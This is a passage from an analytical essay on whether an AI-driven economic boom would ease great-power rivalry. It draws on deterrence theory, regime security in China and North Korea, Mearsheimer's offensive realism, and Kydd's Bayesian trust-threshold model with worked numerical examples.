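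AI could undo this only if it let a state either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at once, and get thousands of steps right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. The defender can lower that chance further by using decoys or by moving its launchers at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

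A good missile shield would have a similar problem. Fearon suggests that a determined state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide them offshore. He notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. He thinks the only AI capability that could plainly defeat all such measures is something close to mind control, which he considers fanciful.

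If Fearon is right, B doesn't have to match A's 2,000 units as long as it has a few well-hidden nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on strength, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker. A greedy A would then find B's capital nearly impossible to take at any level of wealth.

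Nuclear deterrence has limits. Most states have no nuclear weapons of their own, and Fearon grants that AI could help an attacker seize territory from them, or land that a nuclear state didn't consider vital. He guesses that AI will also favour the defender in conventional war, since attackers have to cross open ground under better sensors. He allows that AI might weaken nuclear forces as states now deploy them, and that rushing to restore them would then be costly and could be dangerous. He worries more about terrorists and other small groups, which might use AI to make biological weapons. A rich state would have reason to fear such groups even if every government were content.

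### What leaders believe about a rival's AI

Even if Fearon's argument is correct, it may not reassure a government that doesn't believe it. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence in the same collection, holds that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decisionmakers believe and expect. He considers preventive attack the most relevant danger, where a state tries to stop its rival's progress before the rival becomes too powerful.

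Suppose B would lose 100 units if A conquered it, and 20 units, through retaliation and risk, if it carried out sabotage that was certain to stop A's AI programme. B gains from sabotage if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will become able to conquer it and then do so. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A would use such power, it gains from sabotage once it thinks A has more than a 40% chance of getting that power. Fearon may be right that the true figure is close to zero, but B's leaders will act on their own estimate.

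Americans had a similar disagreement about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Jervis quotes an argument from the other side: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Both sides could see the same arsenals but disagreed about how vulnerable their country would be.

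Mueller doesn't think fear of AI will necessarily cause a war. Leaders also have to decide that force will work, and he expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. China might even be content to copy advanced AI after the United States builds it. He worries more about cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, which a government might hope to carry out in secret and which could escalate.

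The available protections can conflict. A state can make its data centres hard to attack, or leave them exposed to show its rival that the state itself can't safely misbehave, but it can't fully do both. Backup facilities and better ways of tracing attacks are more useful, since they protect a state without threatening others. Mueller also advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring. But he concedes that the American government has little influence over these expectations compared with AI companies, which attract investment by raising them.

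## What if rulers fear for their regime rather than their country?

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being invaded, while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. An arsenal can make a country nearly impossible to invade and still not protect its government from its own citizens, generals or provinces. Regime security is the safety of a government's hold on power, as distinct from the safety of the country. According to the textbook chapter *Regime Security*, governments in the developing world worry mostly about dangers from inside their borders.

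Theorists who treat each state as one actor with one national interest, as Glaser knowingly does, leave these dangers out. The simplification works when an invasion would ruin both the ruler and the population, but not when the ruler could lose his office or his life to something that does the country little harm.

Suppose B's ruler must either give up a province or fight for it. If he concedes, he thinks his generals will probably desert him, leaving him a 20% chance of staying in office. If he fights, he thinks B has a 30% chance of winning, and he will stay in office only if it wins. Conceding is better for B as a whole, but fighting is better for the ruler. In the earlier logarithmic case, a state needed a 92% chance of victory for fighting over a thousandfold larger pie to make sense. This ruler needs only a little more than 20%, and a larger pie doesn't change that if he loses his share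 along with his office.

*How leaders' desire to remain in office affects foreign policy* is a collection of essays on choices of this kind. But rulers in trouble don't always gamble. Weiss (2019), an American specialist on Chinese politics, told the House intelligence committee that China has historically been more likely to compromise abroad when it faced instability at home.

### Threats that involve no army

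Krickovic (2016) argues in *Catalyzing conflict* that scholars of the security dilemma have looked almost exclusively at external threats. A government with little legitimacy at home may see foreign interference, real or imagined, as a threat to its survival, and its response may alarm the other side.

Suppose a charity from state A trains election monitors in state B. B's rulers suspect a plot against their regime, so they expel the charity, arrest its local partners and start to harass B's exiles living in A. Voters in A conclude that B is hostile, and their parliament votes to fund B's opposition. B's rulers take the funding as proof of the plot, although neither state has enlarged its army.

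The Chinese Communist Party fears "peaceful evolution", its term for the gradual replacement of communist rule under Western influence, without a war. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* (Beckley and Brands, 2022) quotes three party leaders on this fear. Deng Xiaoping spoke of a "smokeless World War III" and blamed the United States for the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Jiang Zemin warned colleagues in 1998 that Washington wanted to change China's socialist system whether its policy was "containment" or "engagement". Hu Jintao told the foreign ministry in 2003 that hostile Western forces were still trying to do this. Jiang's fear is the hardest to ease, because he saw both friendliness and hostility as signs of the same plot.

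In April 2013 the Party's General Office set out the fear in an internal notice known as Document No. 9. According to the translation in ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013), the office listed seven trends it considered false: constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society, neoliberal economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism" (attacks on the Party's past), and doubts about whether China is still socialist. It accused Western embassies, media and charities of cultivating "anti-government forces" inside China. It also complained about open letters and calls for officials to disclose their assets, a demand Chinese citizens might make without foreign encouragement.

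The drafters predicted that Western pressure would not change as long as the Party ruled, and that the West would keep aiming "Color Revolutions" at China. The term refers to the mass protests that toppled governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005.

The text became public through a leak. ChinaFile's editors were confident that it was authentic but weren't sure whether it reflected the views of the whole leadership or one faction, although the drafters claimed that the leadership had approved it. The journalist Gao Yu later confessed on television to leaking what the state news agency called a "highly confidential document". Her lawyer came close to acknowledging that it was this one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*. A televised confession is weak evidence that Gao leaked the document, but a state news agency would be very unlikely to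 call a forgery "highly confidential".

Some of the interference is real. In February 2026 the CIA released a Chinese-language video aimed at disaffected military officers, as AFP reported in *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026). The video's fictional hero decides that his leaders' power rests on "countless lies". Recruiting spies isn't the same as plotting a revolution, but an official who already believed Jiang would see little difference.

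A successful democracy can also threaten a regime just by existing. Andrew Nathan and Andrew Scobell, whom Beckley and Brands quote, say Taiwan is a problem for Beijing because of its "simply being what it is", a prosperous and democratic Chinese society. China's Ministry of State Security seems to worry about unflattering comparisons too. In January 2026 it warned citizens about online posts that show only the bright side of life abroad, according to the Russian news report *В КНР предостерегли жителей от контента с восхвалением западной культуры*, published by RBC.

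### The lesson of Libya

In 2003 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear weapons programme in return for normal relations with the West. Western governments then recommended the bargain to North Korea. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) cites a 2005 South Korean newspaper report that Seoul had sent its foreign minister to ask Gaddafi to visit Pyongyang and persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm.

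In 2011 Libyans rebelled, Western aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces with UN authorization, and he was dead before the end of the year. On March 22, during the bombing, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which the United States had coaxed the country with "sweet words" about its security. This wording comes from *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, in the partisan American newspaper Workers World. Scott Snyder (2011) concluded in *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea* that Pyongyang would keep its weapons at all costs.

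Kim Jong Un used almost the same phrase fifteen years and a day after that statement. Three weeks into the American and Israeli war with Iran, he praised his country's decision to reject "the enemies' sweet talk", as Stallard (2026) reports in *The Iran war will provoke a new nuclear age*.

The Libyan case is weaker evidence for keeping nuclear weapons than rulers assume. Gaddafi gave up an unfinished weapons programme, and even a finished bomb wouldn't have stopped his own people from rebelling. But it might have deterred foreign air forces from helping the rebels, which is what matters to Kim.

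Iran complicates the lesson further. American forces hit about 1,000 targets there on the first day of the 2026 war and killed many senior figures, but the structure of government survived without nuclear weapons, as Bennett (2026) points out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*. This offers a regime some reassurance, but its leader could still be killed. A 2022 North Korean law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy kills the leadership, and Kuhn (2026), in *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate*, reports that the country wrote this into its constitution in March.

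In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Kim Jong Un wants nuclear weapons to preserve his regime, not to expand his territory (Jooheon Kim, 2026, *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival*). Rubio may be right about the motive, but a ruler who wants only to survive can still be dangerous to others. In 2024, for example, North Korea signed a defence pact with Russia and sent troops to help it fight Ukraine.

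### A world safe for autocracy

A government may try to silence critics in other countries so that it can stay in power at home. If "safety" means the country's safety, this government is greedy, because it wants more than its country needs. If "safety" means the government's own, it is a security seeker whose safety happens to cost other people their freedom. Much of the argument about the Chinese Communist Party turns on this ambiguity. (Its territorial and military aims raise separate questions.)

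Weiss holds that Beijing wants a world safe for autocracy but isn't trying to spread its own system. She testified in 2019 that China had not tried to export revolution or topple democracies since Mao's time. It has used its veto at the United Nations to shield other autocracies, and its growth has shown that development doesn't require democracy. But its aid tends to follow its political interests, whatever kind of government receives it. Similarly, the analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in Democracy Digest, thinks many governments copy China's methods of control willingly.

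Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, argue that Communist Party rule in China clashes with liberal principles but could coexist with an order based on state sovereignty. In a more recent talk, summarised in *A World Safe for Autocracy* by APARC, a Stanford research centre, Weiss pointed to the limits of Beijing's support for Russia's war in Ukraine. Beijing fears American sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. She warned Congress that a new containment policy could turn China into the enemy Washington already imagines it to be.

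Beckley and Brands agree that the Party is afraid and wants a world safe for autocracy, but they think it must weaken democracy abroad to get one. Autocracies often fall in waves, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989, so an uprising in one country endangers rulers in others. A party that fears such waves has reason to prop up dictators and welcome disorder in democracies. Beckley and Brands also think China's leaders sincerely believe that autocracy is superior, which would make them both greedy and insecure.

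Weiss has better evidence than Beckley and Brands on whether China is exporting its system. Beckley and Brands say that Xi Jinping sees rolling back democracy overseas as part of his plan to secure his regime. But they cite his private complaint to President Obama that China was a target of colour revolutions, which shows only that he feared an uprising at home. They are more convincing on how far a defensive aim can reach. China put steep tariffs on nearly all of Australia's major exports after Australia asked for an international investigation into the origins of covid-19. Australian exporters lost the same amount of money whether Beijing was defending its own system or attacking someone else's. The Party's fear also has no obvious limit, just as the gateways that Balfour complained about kept getting further from India.

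### What abundance does to this fear

The evidence that growth can win a regime loyalty comes mainly from China. Beckley and Brands note that its economy grew three times as fast as the democratic average in the 1990s and 2000s, and they think this made it easy to persuade citizens that authoritarian rule suited them. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* recounts that many Western observers expected a richer China to become democratic, but it became more authoritarian. In Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind sees a forerunner of this approach in Aristotle's advice that rulers be only "half-vicious".

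But growth did not make the Party feel safe. By 2011, after three decades of rapid growth, China was spending more on internal security than on its armed forces, according to Weiss. Document No. 9 called the economic outlook favourable but also warned of infiltration.

Growth can also create political demands. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies as they became rich, and Beckley and Brands wonder whether Chinese citizens who have known only rising incomes will stay content when growth slows. An AI boom would postpone the slowdown. But the Party's legitimacy is a positional good to the extent that it depends on outperforming democracies, and if every country got a thousand times richer, the Party could no longer point to China's faster growth as proof that its system works better.

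Wealth alone doesn't reduce the share of income a state must spend on repression. Suppose a state employs one watcher for every fifty citizens and pays them the average wage. The watchers cost 2% of average income per citizen, and they still cost 2% when everyone is a hundred times richer, because their wages rise too. If software does the watching at a fixed cost, the same growth reduces the burden to 0.02%. AI's ability to replace watchers therefore matters more than the wealth it brings. Weiss notes that Ecuador installed Chinese surveillance cameras but had too few people to monitor the footage, a shortage that software could remove. Beckley and Brands add that with machines, autocrats would not have to rely on armies that might rebel.

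A rival's AI could have the opposite effect. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could directly threaten the Party's hold on power, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). He wrote that people with ulterior motives could use faked video and audio in a propaganda war, and he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cybersecurity threats. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises a related worry, that networks of AI accounts could produce persuasive arguments that seem human, at industrial scale. A security ministry has an interest in finding threats, so its warnings are better evidence of what Beijing fears than of what these systems can do.

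China can censor its own internet and build its own AI models. A smaller autocracy that depends on foreign AI would have to trust a foreign company with what its citizens read and hear. Its rulers might then be richer than ever but less sure of staying in power.

A rich world could pay rulers handsomely to retire, but the money alone wouldn't protect them from their successors. Suppose a ruler thinks he has a 95% chance of dying peacefully if he stays in power, and a 70% chance if he steps down and relies on his successors' promise to leave him alone. After the boom he would be rich either way, so a bigger pension would add almost nothing. Only a more believable promise would change his mind, and Gaddafi's death makes such promises harder to believe.

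### Promises a democracy cannot make

Weiss proposes a détente in which democracies and autocracies stop interfering in each other's societies. Washington could stop making videos for Chinese officers, and in return Beijing could stop pressing the Chinese diaspora to keep quiet.

Such a bargain would remove only part of the fear. Suppose B's rulers put their risk of losing power at 2% a year: 0.2 percentage points from invasion, 0.3 from foreign plots, and 1.5 from unrest at home, which foreign news and examples help to encourage. If A renounced invasion and plots, and B's rulers fully believed it, the risk would fall to 1.5%. Their chance of staying in power for twenty years would rise only from 67% to 74%.

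A's government can't promise much about the rest. It doesn't control its newspapers, churches, universities or exile groups, and it can't stop its citizens from living well where B's citizens can see them. A company in A may sell an AI model that anyone can use to learn what happened in Tiananmen Square. If A's president said he had no power over any of this, officials in Beijing might not believe him, since Document No. 9 requires China's own media to be "of one heart and mind with the Party".

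The government in A may not want to stay silent either. Weiss, who argues for coexistence, also told Congress that the mass detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang was far more urgent to highlight than China's loans and technology exports. The Party could hardly accept a détente unless it stopped American officials from following her advice, and many Americans would reject that condition.

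## Can a state ever know that its rival will not turn greedy?

Even if A's president could silence every newspaper and exile group that worries B's rulers, and B's rulers believed that he meant them no harm, he would still leave office one day, and nobody can say what his successor will want. B's rulers can't say what their successors will want either.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, built offensive realism on states' uncertainty about whether their rivals will turn greedy. He concludes that even great powers that want only to survive must seek to dominate.

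### From survival to dominance

Mearsheimer set out the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). In a review, *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), the political scientist Glenn Snyder lists its five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every great power has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is each state's primary goal, and states act rationally.

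A state in this position has neighbours that can hurt it and might one day want to, and it has no authority to call for help (Mearsheimer calls this the "911 problem", after the American emergency number). Its best protection is to be so strong that no one dares attack. Since strength is relative, it gets stronger at the expense of others, and it keeps looking for chances to do so until it is a hegemon, the only great power in its region.

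Great powers expand only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and otherwise wait for a better moment. Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is virtually impossible unless one state could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. The United States is the only state in modern history to become even a regional hegemon. But a hegemon still isn't satisfied, because it tries to stop another from rising elsewhere.

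The third assumption matters most. Kenneth Waltz had tried to derive competition between states from anarchy and the wish to survive. In *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer (2006) makes the same objection as Schweller, that states which only want to survive have no reason to fear each other. But while Schweller wanted theorists to pay more attention to greedy states, Mearsheimer's theory needs only the possibility that one exists or will exist. He accepts that fear would disappear if states could know each other's intentions and all were satisfied. He says that a critic who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

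### Rosato on the evidence

It is easy to agree that no state can be *certain* of another's intentions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) makes the stronger claim that great powers can't even reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. Rosato also thinks that the security dilemma almost always makes great powers compete.

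*Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security, reviews the evidence. It defines "intentions" as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. These differ from its motives, since a security seeker may plan to make itself safer peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. So even a government that correctly identified its rival as a security seeker would not know whether to expect an attack.

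A state's declared aims are weak evidence because only the state knows its own plans. Even in a democracy, a handful of people keep those plans secret and can lie if pressed. A government planning an attack has reason to sound friendly, and a peaceful one may want to sound dangerous to deter attackers.

A state's underlying goals are also hard to establish. Scholars with access to the documents still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony in Europe, and a foreign ministry has to judge a rival's goals without the documents or hindsight.

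Others have suggested that states can trust those that share their ideology. Rosato answers that in the First World War Germany fought four other liberal great powers: Britain, France, Italy and the United States. This is a poor example because the German chancellor answered to the Kaiser rather than to parliament, so it is doubtful that Germany was liberal in the relevant sense. Rosato's better point is that nationalism can lead two governments to put their own countries first even when they agree about how to run a country.

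Rosato also rejects the idea that democratic publics restrain their leaders, arguing that leaders can use their privileged information and their authority over security to get the policies they want. He claims that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. But a democracy assessing another democracy wants to know how often democracies fight each other, rather than how often they fight in general.

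Like Glaser, Rosato thinks a state's weapons are weak evidence of its intentions. He adds that delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Deep arms cuts would be stronger evidence, but they can leave a state vulnerable and make it seem to lack resolve, and great powers have rarely made them.

Rosato says that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. This overstates the case against the UN, whose Charter commits members to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any enforcement action against themselves, so joining constrains the most powerful states little and reveals little about their intentions.

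A state's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour only if the same leader has the same goals and faces the same conditions at home and abroad. Rosato thinks those conditions change constantly.

These objections show that each kind of evidence can mislead, but several weak clues can together be strong evidence. Suppose B thinks A is as likely to be peaceful as aggressive, then learns five facts about A, each twice as likely to be true of a peaceful state as of an aggressive one. If the facts are independent, B should now put the chance that A is peaceful at 32 in 33, or about 97%. But if A is deceiving B, all five facts may come from a single plan, and together they might deserve little more weight than one. Rosato's argument is therefore strongest when the opponent is trying to look harmless.

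### The replies

A year later, *International Security* published *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), which contains responses to Rosato by Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen, along with his reply. Glaser and Kydd had long worked on models in which a state revises its estimate of a rival step by step. In these models, a state only needs information good enough to change which policy is best, even if it remains unsure of its rival's motives.

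Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gives an earlier example of states with such information. He asks why the major powers had not allied against the United States, which was far stronger than any of them. His explanation is that Western Europe and Japan were confident that the United States had no ambitions that could lead to a major war with them. Glaser thinks the expectation of failure can't be the whole explanation, since a more unified Europe would have had the resources to match American power. He refers readers to Owen's work on how a state's domestic ideology helps others learn about its ambitions.

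This is good evidence that great powers can form confident views of each other. Glaser points out that the Europeans' anger about President Bush's unilateral policies at the time did not make them doubt America's basic motives. It is less clear how long such confidence should last. In January 2025, President-elect Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, a territory of America's ally Denmark. Europeans who trusted the United States in 2003 could have been right about its government then and still have had reason to worry 22 years later.

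Rosato kept to his position in his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. He examines relationships that other scholars have described as trusting: Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, France and Germany from 1919 to 1930, Japan and the United States in the same years, and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. He argues that in every case the two sides were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

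Three of these pairs later went to war: Germany and Russia in 1914, France and Germany in 1939, and Japan and the United States in 1941. Britain and the United States have not fought since. An American who judged in 1925 that Japan's government was peaceful might have been right, but he would have been wrong to plan on Japan staying peaceful until 1945.

### Present motives and future ones

Some people in a rival's capital know what it wants today, so a spy could steal that information, a defector could reveal it, or the government could try to prove it. None of these methods would show what the rival will want in fifteen years, even if its government opened all its files, because the people who will decide may not be in office yet and may not have made up their minds.

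The International Security brief lists several ways in which a state's intentions can change. New leaders bring new ideas, and existing leaders sometimes change their minds. Shifts in power, new technology and new alliances also give a government reason to reconsider. A government may become able to afford to act on a wish it already had, like the one in the earlier model that spent nothing on spreading its creed until it grew rich.

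Suppose B is certain that A is a security seeker today, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that A will turn greedy. The chance that A remains a security seeker for twenty years is 54%. Better intelligence about A's present motives can't improve this figure, since B already knows them with certainty. B could become more confident only by finding something that makes A less likely to change, such as a constitution that makes it hard for one leader to start a war. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance over twenty years would be 82%.

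Doubts about a rival's future motives are harder to remove than doubts about its present ones, but they are often less urgent. State B doesn't have to know what its rival A will want in fifteen years if it would notice the change in time to respond. If B could build adequate defences in two years, it can safely wait when A would need five years to build an invasion force, but not when A would need only one. Fast technological growth could shorten the warning time and give A new opportunities that change what it wants.

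Mearsheimer doesn't think states can rely on waiting. In the 2006 interview, he says that the future intentions of other states are "simply unknowable". The interviewer brings up Mikhail Gorbachev, who cut back the Soviet forces most useful for a surprise attack and gradually persuaded the West that he was sincere. Mearsheimer replies that the West relaxed because the Soviet empire collapsed, not because Gorbachev had signaled good intentions. He concedes that hostile relationships can turn into friendly ones, but he says there is no account of how a state could assure others about its goals "now and especially in the future".

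### What uncertainty justifies

Uncertainty about the future does not by itself mean that a state should try to dominate its region. Snyder points out that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with Mearsheimer's five assumptions, yet Waltz thinks that states should seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. Aggression follows from the assumptions only if states also place a very high value on security, which Mearsheimer does not state as an assumption. Slenzok similarly argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that the theory treats national survival as an absolute goal, whereas economists expect people to trade one goal against another.

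According to Snyder, Mearsheimer argues that the safest course is to become a hegemon now, because nobody can tell how much power is appropriate today, and today's amount may not be enough tomorrow. But states balance small risks against large harms, and Mearsheimer himself recommends doing so. In 2006 he said that, as an American, he would like the United States to be the only country with nuclear weapons, because one can never be certain about the future. Yet he had opposed invading Iraq, even if the alternative was living with Iraqi nuclear weapons, because he expected the war to be a disaster. He said the same calculation had applied to China and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

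Mearsheimer's judgment about Iraq is sensible, and it implies that what a state gives up for a policy matters as much as the doubt that motivates it. Removing a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units is worth 10 units, so a state that gives up 50 to remove it is worse off on average. A state might reasonably give up more than 10 if the loss would be its own destruction, but there would still be a limit. Once Mearsheimer allows such losses to count, his disagreement with Glaser is largely about how often expansion is worth them.

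The historical record of expansion is discouraging. Snyder notes that Japan and Nazi Germany tried to become regional hegemons and failed. Such attempts frighten other states into forming alliances, so a state that expands to be safe may end up with more enemies. Mearsheimer replies that offensives often succeed and that conquest can benefit the conqueror. He adds that if aggression always defeated itself, rational states would have no reason to fear each other and would live in peace. This is a fair objection to the claim that expansion always fails. But if expansion usually fails, a security seeker has good reason not to try it, even though it still has to worry about a reckless or lucky neighbour.

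Snyder also notes that Mearsheimer's account leaves little room for the security dilemma, in which precautions merely look threatening. Mearsheimer's great powers protect themselves by taking territory and power from their neighbours, so the neighbours are right to be afraid. If A and B were both security seekers and both followed Mearsheimer's advice, each would become the threat that the other had feared. Snyder adds that doing nothing can be dangerous too, since a rival might exploit a state that fails to deter it. That danger is a reason for A to keep ten good divisions, but it doesn't justify seizing half of B.

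### Mearsheimer's case against Glaser

In *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) sets aside his doubts about signals and the offense-defense balance and asks whether a government could safely follow Glaser's advice. He identifies two problems.

Glaser describes how rational states should behave, but accepts that real ones have often behaved recklessly. For the theory to make the world more peaceful, leaders in many countries would have to start thinking differently, and he doesn't explain what would make them do so.

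The second concerns the first state to adopt the theory. Its rivals might still attack when a rational state would not, and its potential allies might be slow to help or reckless themselves. Mearsheimer thinks this state would do best to become much stronger than everyone else. It might also have to consider preventive war against a rising power that could one day foolishly try to dominate. He stops short of advising it to seek hegemony.

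The first-mover problem is serious, but the remedy is doubtful. Mearsheimer grants that a reckless state may attack even a much stronger opponent, and that offensive measures would probably make reckless states feel threatened and respond more aggressively. Glaser's theory need not lead a state to trust a dangerous neighbour, since it allows a state to arm heavily when it thinks its neighbour is probably greedy. But it has a gap when the neighbour is irrational, because it prescribes strategies for facing a rational adversary.

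Mearsheimer's objection also depends on a reading of history that he doesn't share. In a footnote, he says he often sees states calculating strategically where defensive realists see them acting recklessly. If he is right, the first-mover would mostly face states that weigh costs and risks, which is the situation Glaser's theory is designed for.

The same difficulty would affect a government that found Drexler's arithmetic convincing. It might decide that half of a pie a thousand times larger was plenty, but it would have to protect itself from rivals that still thought in terms of winning and losing.

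### If all great powers must act alike

If offensive realism is right, a greedy state and a security seeker would act the same way, so learning a rival's type, which matters so much to Glaser, would have little practical use. Even if abundance satisfied everything A's citizens want, A's government would still be unsure of B's intentions and would keep trying to increase its share of world power.

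That share doesn't grow when the pie does. Diminishing returns might stop A from wanting more wealth, but they don't apply in the same way to armies, since A's army is useful to the extent that it can defeat or hold off B's. (Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a large enough army leaves no gaps in its line, is an exception.)

Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, traces great-power competition over 226 years, during which average world income grew roughly fifteenfold. India's World's summary of the article, also titled *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, quotes him as saying that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". If he is right that competition persisted throughout, growth on that scale did not end it. But he counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely without fighting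 each other directly. Abundance would therefore not have to end competition in order to prevent wars.

Other realists doubt that uncertainty forces every state to act the same way. In The National Interest's *Realism and Foreign Policy Strategies*, a critic of a realist programme for American policy argues that the assumptions of anarchy and uncertain intentions can't produce a single strategy for all great powers. Jervis's contrast between Britain, which could safely wait after 1815, and Austria, which thought it couldn't, supports this.

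Matthew Rendall gives a different reason for pessimism in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*. He argues that states can survive under many policies but that remaining a great power is hard, and that the states that manage it behave as if they were maximizing their influence rather than their security. If so, abundance could make most states content while the most powerful were still those that wanted more. The contented states would then have good reason to be afraid, whatever they knew about one another.

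In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Maurizio Tinnirello connects the theory with AI and global hegemony. He notes the hope that AI will help humanity overcome war, injustice and inequality, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist would ask who could enforce this principle. A government that accepted it would have to trust its rivals' current and future governments to keep to it. If Fearon is wrong and superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, the first state to build it might also gain the global hegemony that Mearsheimer considered virtually impossible. That state might share its wealth generously, but other states would depend on each of its later governments to keep sharing.

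## How many greedy states does it take to keep the others afraid?

A government can never be certain that a rival is harmless, but it can ask how sure it needs to be before trust is worth the risk. Andrew Kydd models this decision using a rule for how states learn from evidence and a comparison of what a state gains by trusting a security seeker with what it loses by mistakenly trusting a greedy state.

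### Learning from what a rival does

Bayesian updating is the rule for how far to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Evidence matters only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another.

Suppose state B thinks there is a 10% chance that state A is greedy, and then A builds a fleet. B believes that a greedy state in A's position would build one 80% of the time and a security seeker 40% of the time. Out of 100 states like A, 8 of the 10 greedy states would build a fleet, and so would 36 of the 90 security seekers. So 8 of the 44 builders are greedy, and B should raise its estimate from 10% to about 18%.

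Kydd used this kind of reasoning in his 1997 article *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* and also worked out when a security seeker can calm its rivals by not building. Whether B should worry about 18% depends on what B could lose.

### The trust threshold

Let R be the value a state places on mutual cooperation, T on exploiting a rival that cooperates, P on neither side cooperating, and S on being exploited. A security seeker ranks these R, T, P, S from best to worst, while a greedy state ranks T above R.

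Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates. A state that cooperates can expect *p*R + (1 − *p*)S, and one that doesn't can expect *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Cooperating is at least as good when *p*(R − T) is at least (1 − *p*)(P − S), which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. A security seeker gains R − T by returning a rival's cooperation instead of exploiting it, and loses P − S by cooperating when the rival does not. If every security seeker cooperates and no greedy state does, *p* is the chance that the rival is a security seeker.

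Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The threshold is then 2/3, or 0.67, so a security seeker does better by cooperating even if nearly a third of the states it might face are greedy. These numbers might suit a trade agreement, where a cheated state loses some money. If being exploited means being conquered, S should be far lower. With S = −16 and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 18/19, or 0.95. A greedy minority of just over 5% is now enough to stop security seekers from cooperating, and B's original suspicion of 10% is above that level.

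Fear still needs some greedy states to feed on, but if defeat is terrible enough, it doesn't need many.

### Where the new wealth goes

Suppose AI brings a boom worth 17 on the same scale. Its effect on trust depends on which of the four outcomes it improves.

| Outcomes that the boom improves | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold | Greedy share that a security seeker can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
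| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | −16 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Only mutual cooperation | 21 | 3 | 2 | −16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Mutual cooperation and mutual arming | 21 | 3 | 19 | −16 | 0.66 | 34% |
| All except being exploited | 21 | 20 | 19 | −16 | 0.97 | 3% |
| All four | 21 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | 5% |

If only mutual cooperation can deliver the boom, the threshold falls to 0.50. That might be the case if rivals had to pool their chips and research, or if any serious quarrel between them would wreck the supply chains the boom relied on. A security seeker would then have good reason to cooperate with a rival that was as likely to be greedy as not.

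If each state gets the boom unless a rival conquers it, the threshold *rises* to 0.97. A and B are both much better off, but each gains no more than before by returning the other's cooperation, and loses nearly twice as much if its trust is misplaced. A world of self-sufficient states, each with its own robots and power plants, would be much like this.

The threshold is 0.66 if an attack would destroy the boom for both attacker and victim but an arms race would not. If even a conquered state would share in the boom, the boom leaves the threshold unchanged, because it raises the value of all four outcomes equally.

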